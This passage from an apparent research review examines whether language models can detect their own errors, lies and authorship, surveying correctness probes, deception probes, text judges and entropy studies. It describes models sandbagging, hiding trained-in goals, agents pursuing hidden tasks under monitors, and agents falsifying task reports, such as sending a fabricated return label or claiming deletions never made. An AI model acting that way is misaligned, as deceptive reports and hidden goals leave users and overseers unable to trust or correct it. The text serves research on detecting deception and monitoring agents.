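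The advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable after roughly layers 10 to 15 and then grew with depth. This pattern fits an advantage that comes from recalling facts, which models seem to do gradually over their layers. No layer showed a consistent advantage in mathematics. The evidence for this is stronger on MATH, where each pair of models disagreed on at least 2,500 questions, than on GSM1K, where they disagreed on 142 to 216.

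Ashuach and colleagues conclude that difficulty in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect. But their probes used only activations at the question, before the target had written anything. A factual answer takes a few tokens, and the model may already be recalling it at the end of the question. A mathematical solution can run to hundreds of tokens, and activations at the question may not predict a mistake made halfway through. So the result leaves open whether a model has privileged knowledge of its mathematical errors while it is making them.

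### Difficulty and the attempt itself

Some studies do probe a model while it reasons, but difficulty can mislead them too. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the usual AUROC into two parts:

AUROC = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

AUROC_within compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem, and AUROC_between compares them across different problems. λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same problem. A detector that uses only the problem gives every attempt at it the same score, so its AUROC_within is 0.5. If each problem has only one attempt, λ is 0, and even a very high AUROC can't show that a probe has detected anything about the attempt.

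Problem difficulty alone can produce high scores for predicting whether an answer is correct. Bulut predicted the correctness of 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, from whether the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. Most problems had only one other attempt. The method achieved an AUROC of 0.873 without using the text of the problem or the answer. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that reads a smaller model's activations after four tokens of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, among answers to the same problem.

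*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a signal that difficulty can't fully explain. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times on every token. In each logic puzzle, the model had to decide from a list of facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A probe read the activations up to the 48th token of the model's reasoning, and the study used only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then.

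The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the model's own tokens. But the number of proof steps and the length of the prompt alone scored 0.686. On 1,164 new and mostly harder puzzles, token probabilities and simple facts about the puzzle did about as well as the probe (0.681 against 0.683).

Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), so the activations must have contained some information about the attempt. Most of this information was apparently also visible in the text. A simple classifier based on word frequencies chose the right answer in 75% of the same pairs, and a fine-tuned language model that read the text chose it in 72%. On an earlier set of puzzles, the probe did better than the fine-tuned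 reader at comparing answers to the same puzzle, so the activations of the model that wrote the answer may have a small advantage.

The signal may also be specific to how this model fails at these puzzles. In most pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner, and the probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the rest. On school mathematics problems, the probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

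### When the finished answer is available

A model that reads someone else's text can usually see the finished answer and check it against its own knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested how much seeing the answer helps. They fine-tuned whole models, rather than training probes, to predict whether a target model had correctly answered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table gives the AUROCs for the two largest models.

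| Target | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

When the answer was available, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did. Qwen is the stronger model on this exam (83.5% correct against 78.3%), so it more often distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Without the answer, the two predicted Llama's correctness about equally well. The AUROCs are more informative than the accuracies Xiao and colleagues emphasise (78.2% for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama without the answer), because always predicting that Llama is right would be about 78% accurate.

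A difference in strength between the two models could still hide a small advantage in predicting oneself. Averaging the two models' gains from judging themselves cancels that difference, because each model counts once as a judge of itself and once as a judge of the other. Given only the question, Qwen gained 0.031 from being its own judge and Llama lost 0.006, an average gain of about 0.013. The same calculation gives average gains of 0.005 and 0.009 for two pairs of smaller models in Xiao and colleagues' tests, and 0.013 for Kadavath and colleagues' models. With the answer included, the average is slightly negative for both pairs with published AUROCs (about −0.02 and −0.01).

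These differences are tiny, and Xiao and colleagues report two results for the same combination of models that differ by 0.011. Still, the pattern fits the results on factual disagreements. A model may have a slight advantage in predicting whether it will know an answer, but that advantage seems to matter little once a reader can check the answer.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a single "general correctness model", based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. Its AUROC on MMLU averaged 0.866, compared with 0.825 for predictors each trained on a single model's record. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (0.867 against 0.835). The general model had eight times as many training examples, which may explain some of the gain. But it also outperformed a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record (0.876 against 0.853), although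 it had never seen Phi-3-mini's answers. Much of what predicts correctness is therefore common to many models.

The same may be true of behaviour more generally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own or each other's responses. Each model predicted the other's responses as well as the other model predicted its own.

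### Confident mistakes

A model may also be a poor judge of its own answers because its activations reflect its confidence in them. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, recorded four models' activations at the end of their answers to questions about mathematics and films. Lu then asked each model, in a separate prompt, whether its answer was correct, and compared wrong answers the model endorsed with right answers it rejected.

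For each subject, Lu found the direction in the model's activations that separated right answers from wrong ones, then tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests, wrong answers that the model had endorsed tended to rank above right answers that it had rejected. These cases are unusual, because Lu kept only confident judgements on questions that a model had answered both rightly and wrongly. But they show that a probe trained to detect correctness can mainly detect whether the model accepts its own answer. This could be privileged knowledge about what the model believes, but it would be misleading when the model is confidently wrong.

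A second model reading an answer can catch the writing model's confident mistakes if it doesn't share them. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* compares the writing model's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, with the reading model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it rates the answer. Both use only the probabilities each model assigns. On MMLU, the reading model's perplexity predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the writing model's entropy. On TriviaQA without reference documents, the writing model's entropy was slightly better, at 0.779 to 0.750.

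The readers in these tests had an advantage because they were at least as accurate as the authors. In one TriviaQA pair, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the reader's perplexity scored 0.42, while the author's entropy scored 0.847. The reader's perplexity was apparently no higher on the author's mistakes than on its correct answers.

### What a reader loses

The results of *Masked by Consensus* suggest roughly how much a reader loses without the author's activations. Across all factual questions, the best peer-probe achieved more than 90% of the self-probe's margin above guessing, even for the target with the largest self-advantage. For most other targets, it matched or beat the self-probe. Nearly all of the signal in the question is therefore available to another model.

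Much of that signal comes from the topic. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes on the target's activations kept 54% to 75% of their margin above guessing.

The loss is concentrated in the roughly one in five factual questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. A reader model that can answer the question correctly can check the author's answer directly. Otherwise, it has to rely on the wording and on how hard such questions usually are. The author's activations could help in that case, but the self-probes' low scores suggest they would help only a little.

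Adding more readers may not help much if they make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge fixed true and false claims. If two readers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two readers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.28, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for probes on activations, both accept about 8.5%. The correlation for the models' written answers was similar, at 0.25. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation for one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

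## Can deception be read from a transcript by a model that did not write it?

A false statement is a lie only if its author believes it is false. Truth probes don't test what the author believes, and models can infer it only from signs in the text. To study deception, researchers therefore need texts by authors whose intentions they know. They often instruct a model to be honest or dishonest and compare its activations in the two cases.

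### One reply, two instructions

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, introduced the instruction-pair probe in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train one:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Teacher-force it as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
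3. Record the activations at the reply's tokens in one layer, leaving out the last five tokens.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction was present.

To score a new reply, the probe averages its scores over the reply's tokens.

The model doesn't lie during this training, because it chooses none of the words. Each reply appears equally often under both labels. If 200 statements produce 400 examples, a classifier that receives only the replies must give both copies of each statement the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The activations differ only because attention carries information from the instruction to the later tokens. A second model would need the instruction to tell which label the blue whale sentence had, and anyone who could read the instruction could determine the label without a probe.

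Natarajan and colleagues explain that leaving out the last tokens keeps the probe from detecting whether the statement is true. Both classes contain the same statements, so truth alone couldn't separate them, but whether the ending fits the instruction could. After an instruction to deceive, a model may give "smallest" a higher probability than "largest", so a probe that included the ending might learn to detect how improbable the ending was. Stopping at "The blue whale is the" removes most of that cue.

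Probe performance depends heavily on the wording of the instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the choice of layer. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. But the facts are the same in both classes, so changing them should matter little whatever the probes detect. The result is equally compatible with probes that detect the role the instruction assigns. Distinguishing between these explanations requires tests on other kinds of deception.

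### Lies that the model writes itself

Apollo tested its probe on replies the model had sampled itself, in scenarios such as concealing insider trading or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a safety test). Natarajan and colleagues report that the AUROCs were above 0.96. The probe had therefore learned something that also distinguished some of the model's own lies, even though its training text contained no lies and wasn't written by the model.

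Another of Apollo's results is weaker than it first appeared. Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. With the threshold set as Apollo's paper described, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing dataset. This correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

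Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also compared this kind of probe with a judge, a separate language model that reads the transcript and rates how likely it is to contain a lie. They instructed 31 open models to answer trivia questions honestly or to lie, and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly without such instructions. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, received the conversation and any written reasoning, but not the instruction. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies identified as honest. Guessing gives 0.5.

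| Model that answered | Written reasoning | Probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | no | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| GLM-5.1 | yes | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | yes | 0.84 | 0.98 |

When there was no reasoning to read, the judge did little better than guessing. It could probably identify many wrong answers, but a wrong trivia answer may be an honest mistake, and the researchers counted a rating as detecting a lie only if it expressed near certainty. The probe used the activations of the model that had received the instruction, so it had access to information missing from the visible conversation. A second model rereading the conversation without the instruction would lack that information, as the judge did.

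Judges do much better when lies contradict common knowledge. In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI entered a lie-detection competition that ranked methods using a model's internals separately from methods that didn't. Its text-based method asked a small judge to answer each question itself, list the claims in the reply and then assess them. This reached an average AUROC of 0.926 on the competition's validation data. Adding the suspect model's output probabilities and, in some cases, a linear probe raised the average to 0.945. Most of the lies were false factual claims, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country, so a judge could detect them without evidence of intent.

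A model can also lie because of its training, with no instruction in the conversation. Cooney and colleagues built 13 such "model organisms", models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. Some, for example, treated every user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on these models, and its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. A probe trained on answers to the question "did you lie?" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65. The judge reached 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers kept only examples whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

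When the researchers put the instruction about gender back into an ordinary model's prompt, the instruction-pair probe's AUROC was still only 0.68, so training wasn't the only cause of its failure. The probe had apparently learned something about pretending to be deceptive that this more specific instruction did not produce.

### Different probes for different lies

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether better instructions would fix this. They wrote pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of replies sampled from Gemma 2 9B. Some datasets came from MASK, a benchmark that gives models reasons to contradict the answers they give when asked neutrally. The table shows AUROCs for four datasets and the average.

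| Dataset | Default instructions | Best targeted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly prompted lies | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe, chosen on separate data, averaged 0.721. No single probe worked well on everything, and on the known facts the default probe scored lies as less deceptive than honest replies. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson was told to downplay certain information, and the default probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to honesty that is inappropriate for the role. If so, it partly measures how well a reply fits its instructions, which is closer to plausibility than to deception.

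The scores in the right-hand column are optimistic because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. To check how much this mattered, they chose a probe using half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. On new synthetic datasets, each covering one type of deception, the probe matched to that type beat the default probe in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. Matching a probe to the type of deception therefore helps, but the types overlap.

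Although transfer was weak, the activations did contain a signal, since probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. But the probes may have relied on a dataset's style or subject rather than a general sign of deception. EleutherAI saw the same problem in its competition work. All five linear probes it tested on a wide range of datasets ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset.

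Fuller access to a model doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors on the replies of four models, first adding the models' word probabilities and then more and more hidden layers. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, but further layers added little. More access did not always help with types of lies missing from the training data, but larger probes did.

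*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports a more hopeful result for Llama 3.1 8B on three deception datasets not used in training. Probes that used only a few principal components of the activations transferred nearly as well as probes trained directly on the new data. This suggests that different kinds of deception share some components, while others make the probe less reliable. It is difficult to know which components to keep, but the researchers found that a language model could identify some of the useful ones by interpreting the texts that activated each component most and least.

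### Training on text from other authors

Instruction-pair probes are trained on text the model did not write, then tested on lies it wrote itself. This change of author could explain some of their failures, since a model's own samples are usually more predictable to it than other text. Natarajan and colleagues' near-perfect scores after training on the same kind of data as the test set seem to support this explanation, but the training data also covered the same scenarios, which could account for the high scores too.

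In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) show that training probes on off-policy text, which the probed model did not write, can work well if the data are varied enough. They assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts, almost all off-policy. In each false transcript, the assistant contradicts something stated earlier or a well-known fact, so the label doesn't depend on which model reads it. For many examples, the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation and supplied the answer "Yes" or "No" themselves. When they included replies sampled from a model, they added off-policy replies in the same setting so that a probe couldn't use the source of the text to predict the label.

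For many of the tests, they asked a similar question after the model's reply and compared the probe's scores for the two possible answers:

contrast = f(transcript + "Yes") − f(transcript + "No")

If "Yes" scores 0.9 and "No" scores 0.2 (invented numbers), the contrast is 0.7, which suggests that "Yes" would be the lie. Both versions contain the same conversation, so subtracting one score from the other removes any general tendency to score that conversation high or low.

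They then tested the probes on the activations of AI agents. Some agents had only an ordinary task, while others also had instructions to pursue a hidden one. On the SHADE-Arena tasks, the best probe identified steps towards the hidden task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' visible actions. The instructions for the hidden task were in the context of the model being probed, but the text monitors did not receive them. Detecting those instructions would not have been enough to identify the steps towards the hidden task, however, because the steps that agents took before starting on it counted as honest.

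The probes kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts. Off-policy text can therefore be enough to train a probe that detects on-policy deception, at least in these tests. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not train matching probes on the same amount of on-policy text, so the result doesn't show whether off-policy text works equally well for training.

### The same words from a liar and an honest model

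Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested two model organisms that gave the same reply, denying that they had a particular hidden goal, when only one had been trained to pursue it. With their reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but probes on the models' own activations separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. A third model that read only the two denials could not have told them apart.

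A general difference between the two models could also have shifted the scores. In a second test, the researchers compared each of eight organisms' denials of its real hidden goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five organisms and 0.63 for the worst. This test keeps the model the same but changes the questions, which could also affect the scores, so neither test is perfect by itself.

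A person with access to the organisms' output probabilities could also have detected many of the false denials without reading activations. The researchers asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and measured the probability it gave to admitting the lie. This score had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the 0.908 of a complex probe with several million parameters.

EleutherAI's experiment with identical replies shows that a reader can succeed without such access. The researchers found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time. They paired all 120 questions with the same apology for not knowing the answer, which was false for the first group and true for the second. Three judge models still identified the false denials with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76.

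The judges seem to have used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. Whether one judge knew the answer to a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. Once questions were grouped by whether that judge knew the answer, the separation remaining within groups was statistically indistinguishable from chance. A reader may therefore detect lies entirely through its own knowledge, even when the label concerns what the author knew. Detection would probably fail on facts that only one of the two models had learned.

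### Replaying an agent's transcript

Agents often report on long tasks that the user didn't watch, and a misleading report may be detectable only by comparing it with what the agent did. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether one fixed reader model could help detect such reports by other models. They gave nine models tasks in simulated email, shopping and music services, with pressures such as a broken file or an order from an apparent authority. In one task, an agent had to forward a friend the email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own "return label" file, sent that instead and reported that it had sent the printable label.

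A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each report with the record of actions and results. It distinguished three kinds of deception:

- Falsification is an explicit claim that the record contradicts.
- Concealment leaves out an important fact that the agent had already encountered.
- Equivocation uses evasive wording about a problem that the agent had already encountered.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, which had written none of them, and trained a separate linear probe for each kind of deception on its activations at layer 27. A transcript's score was the highest score of any token in the agent's text. The researchers had few real examples of concealment or equivocation, so they also trained on artificial ones written by Gemini. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) found that adding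 artificial examples can help as much as doubling the number of real ones, but that adding too many makes probes worse.

The table shows the results on 332 real transcripts by Gemini models. The last three columns give the share of deceptive transcripts caught at different rates of false alarms per turn.

| Target | Deceptive transcripts | AUROC | 1% false alarms | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
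| Falsification | 37 | 0.979 | 19% | 57% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 39 | 0.943 | 18% | 36% | 74% |

The AUROCs are high, but the probes missed most deceptive transcripts at the strictest threshold. Transcripts in the benchmark average 16 turns, so the share of honest transcripts with at least one false alarm could be higher than the rates in the table. Only two of the 39 deceptive transcripts contained no falsification, so these results are very weak evidence about concealment and equivocation.

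The reader could have achieved these scores without detecting an intention to deceive. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported deleting all the eligible email threads when it had deleted none. The transcript contained the evidence against that claim, so the reader could detect a conflict between the report and the record, much as other readers detect unsupported answers. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the probes with a text classifier or with the reader's surprisal, so it is unclear whether the activations were more useful than simpler signals.

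The labels have the same limit. If one agent overlooks an error message and another decides to hide it, but both produce the same text, the judge has no basis for labelling them differently. Zhang and colleagues accept this and define deception as misleading reporting, whatever the agent intended. Their judge checks that the agent had received the relevant evidence before it wrote the report. This shows that the agent could have known about the problem, but not whether it took the evidence into account.

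Text can still be good evidence of intent. Making a replacement file and sending it under the original filename is hard to explain as an oversight. But a probe trained on these labels learns to reproduce the judge's reading of such evidence. To find out whether it detects anything more, researchers would need labels from outside the transcript, such as the agent's hidden instructions or its answers in other conversations.

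### Asking a model whether a reply is a lie

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog in August, used labels of this kind. The researchers first asked a model a question neutrally, then again under pressure, for example while it played a company's spokesperson. They treated a reply that contradicted the neutral answer as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with full information about how the researchers had produced them, which changed about 25% of the labels.

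The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. They used no probes, so the results are evidence about behaviour, not about what the original activations represent. On the types of lies used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Training on more types of lies did not help.

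These detectors were trained on lies that the models had generated themselves, so off-policy training text can't be the only reason lie detectors transfer badly. Transfer seemed to depend on how similar the lies looked. A detector trained on models denying they could work with text drawings also caught models that pretended to be bad at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the labelled lies may not have been lies. A model playing a spokesperson might temporarily accept the company's version of events, and a model that changes its answer to agree with a user may just be uncertain.

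Without fine-tuning, models of all sizes did better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" about the same conversation. This may be because a model playing a role stays in that role when addressed directly. However, the two main prompts also differed in format. Models could explain their reasoning and give a score from 1 to 100 when asked about another AI, but had to answer with a single letter when asked about themselves, so the advantage may come partly from the extra reasoning or the finer scale. EleutherAI also had models judge their own conversations as if another model had written them, which worked very well for Qwen 3.5 27B but not for the Gemma and Nemotron models.

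## Does a model process its own words differently from another author's?

A model's input contains no record of which words the model sampled itself. In a chat, though, it contains role markers, special tokens that open each turn and assign it to a speaker. The usual roles are the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user, the assistant, the assistant's hidden reasoning and the output of a tool. The markers and the style of the text are both clues to whose words the model is reading.

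### Markers and style

In ordinary chats, markers and style nearly always go together. Users ask questions, and hidden reasoning is full of phrases such as "The user wants". A probe that learned from such chats to predict the speaker might therefore detect only the style. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, separate the two with what they call role probes:

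1. Take passages of ordinary web text that don't come from conversations.
2. Wrap the same passage in the markers for each of the five roles.
3. Record the activations at the passage's tokens, and train a linear probe to predict which role's markers surround them.
4. Apply the probe to real conversations.

The words are the same under every label, as in the instruction pairs used to train deception probes, so the probe can only distinguish the labels by how the markers change the activations.

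Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening, with the open model gpt-oss-20b as the reader. With the correct markers, the probe's probability that a token was reasoning averaged 85% for the reasoning tokens, 3% for the user's tokens and 5% for the assistant's answers. The average for the reasoning tokens was still 83% when the researchers deleted all the markers, and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's. In the latter case, the probe gave the reasoning tokens only a 2% probability of being the user's.

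They found similar results in four models with 200 real conversations. When the markers wrongly presented users' messages as tool output, the probes followed the style of the text rather than the markers, giving the messages a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's and at most a 20% probability of being a tool's.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the models represent "marked as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same thing. The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that style moves activations further along the probe's directions than the markers do. The probe's training data contained no conflicts between style and markers, and the probe had to divide its probability among five roles. The activations may also contain the marker in a form that this probe doesn't use. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) asked models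 directly who had sent a message. Some models relied more on content and others more on structure, so style may not always have more influence than markers.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) searches 25 chat models for a part of the activations that distinguishes the model's own messages from both the user's and the system's. Twelve of the models apparently lack such a part. In models that have it, inserting it into a user's message made the model claim that message as its own. A model can therefore represent a message as its own without having written it, so finding this representation doesn't show that the model can identify its own writing.

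### Five models reading one another's answers

Role markers can assign a text to the assistant, but they don't show whether the model reading it also wrote it. In May 2026, Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether the entropy of a model's predictions differs between its own text and other models' text. Five post-trained models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" Each model then read all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn, and the researchers averaged the entropy of its predictions over the tokens.

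Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Some answers being easier to predict doesn't explain this, because if Llama's were the easiest, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's. Some models being more confident readers doesn't explain it either, because a confident reader would have low entropy on every author's answers, with no particular advantage for its own.

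In the largest models tested, the entropy gap between a model's own text and other models' text was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token. For example, a model with an entropy of 0.3 nats on its own text and 0.6 on another's (invented values) is in effect choosing among 1.35 equally likely tokens on its own text and 1.82 on the other's. Asvin G. and Lindsey also report a much larger contrast for Llama, with a median of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages. But the web pages also differ from the answers in subject, genre and format, so the comparison among the five models is better evidence about authorship.

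Llama also read the answers in the user's turn and with no chat markers. It had its lowest entropy on its own answers in every format, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on every author's answers. This is further evidence that Llama's answers aren't inherently easier to predict, but the base version hadn't written any of them, so the test doesn't show how a base model reads its own text.

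### Size and post-training

The gap grew with model size, from close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters to its largest in those with about 70 billion. The 2-billion models sometimes had slightly higher entropy on their own text.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also tracked OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, through its post-training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table compares the model's entropy on its own text with its average entropy on answers from the five models in the first test.

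| After this stage | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without markers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about equal | about equal |
| Supervised fine-tuning | lower on its own text | higher on its own text |
| DPO | lower | lower |
| Reinforcement learning | lower, with a wider gap | lower, with a much wider gap |

The first two stages used text that the model in training did not sample, so the gap can appear without a model training on its own samples. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback loop in which training makes the model more confident during the assistant's turn, so its own words become less surprising to it, which makes its next predictions even more confident.

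These two comparisons are weaker than the one among the five models because they aren't reciprocal. Each OLMo version read its own answers, which changed from stage to stage, and a fixed set of answers by other models. If post-training made OLMo's writing more predictable to any reader, the gap would grow without OLMo gaining a special advantage on its own text. The comparison across model sizes has the same problem, because a small model writes differently from a large one. Having OLMo's versions read one another's answers, as the five models did, could test this.

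### Pirates and scientists

Asvin G. and Lindsey then tested whether the gap comes from the network itself or from the Assistant, the default character that post-training teaches it to play. They instructed all five models to write and read as a pirate, and then as a scientist. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text, so the gap doesn't require the default character.

Next, Llama wrote texts under eight personas and read each text under all eight. The same network now wrote and read every text, but entropy was still higher when the persona in the reading prompt differed from the one that had written the text. Entropy was lowest when both were the default Assistant. The effect was much weaker in the base model.

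Entropy depended on whether the text was what Llama would have written under its current instructions. If it had depended only on whether Llama wrote the text, then text Llama wrote as a pirate should have had low entropy under any instructions. The default Assistant's extra advantage could come from its greater share of the training.

Some of what the personas share may be visible inside the network. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few active at a time. When a model played an assigned persona, it kept a core of features associated with the Assistant, but characters in the stories it told lacked that core. This may help explain why the gap persisted when the models wrote as pirates.

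### How surprise changes the next prediction

Asvin G. and Lindsey propose that the model keeps a record of how surprising the last token was and adjusts its confidence accordingly. To measure the relationship, they took a fixed context, added one token from somewhere in the model's ranked list of predictions, and compared the entropy before and after. Twenty tokens from different parts of the list gave twenty measurements for each context. They summarised the results as a straight line:

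(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy of the model's prediction for a token, S is the token's surprisal, and H′ is the entropy of the next prediction. The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprisal, which is zero when the token's surprisal equals its expected value, H, and positive when it is higher. The number a measures how strongly entropy responds to the excess, and β is the change in entropy when there is no excess.

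The earlier example of Australia's capital had an entropy of 0.61 nats. The table shows the formula's results for a = 0.2 and two values of β, all invented.

| Token added | Surprisal | Relative excess | Next entropy if β = 0 | Next entropy if β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.22 | −0.6 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Sydney | 1.90 | 2.1 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The measured a was about the same for post-trained Llama in a chat, post-trained Llama on web text, and base Llama on web text. But β was strongly negative in the chat and close to zero for both models on web text, so entropy in a chat fell even after a token that was as surprising as expected. The researchers say all the chat measurements came from the point where the answer begins, however, so the fall may be specific to an answer's first words.

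The formula can produce a gap between a model's own text and another author's without any information about who wrote it. On a model's own samples, surprisal equals entropy on average, so the first term averages zero. Another author's words are usually more surprising than the model expects, which makes the term positive and raises the entropy of the next prediction.

The base model behaved as this account predicts. When it generated text at a low temperature, it mostly picked likely tokens, and its entropy fell as the text went on. At a temperature of 1, entropy stayed about level, and at a high temperature it rose. So this response to surprise doesn't require post-training.

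The Llama steering experiment described earlier showed that the record of surprise influences confidence. The researchers grouped activations by the surprisal of the last token and averaged each group. Pushing the activations in the first half of the network towards one of these averages changed the entropy of the next prediction by roughly as much as the surprisal that the group represented. Pushing along the trace of entropy itself, over a range of 0.93 nats, changed the prediction's entropy by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap is due to surprise.

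One result suggests that surprise may not fully explain why a model processes its own text differently from another author's. The researchers took conversations in which Llama had written the assistant's turns and replaced those turns with ones written by a small Qwen model, keeping the chat format unchanged. Llama's activations tracked surprisal and entropy in both versions, but the directions that tracked them in its own text were nearly at right angles to those in Qwen's. Llama thus represented the same quantities differently in the two versions. However, the Qwen model had only 3 billion parameters to Llama's 70 billion, and different kinds of words may be surprising in its text. A swap between two equally capable models would be more informative.

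### The model's own words after the wrong question

Another experiment separates authorship from expectation more directly by using prefills, text that someone else places at the start of the assistant's turn for the model to continue. Asvin G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of requests, one open and one specific, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They first checked that post-trained Llama strongly preferred certain topics in the open version. In 50 attempts at each open request, it chose the same topic much more often than the base model did.

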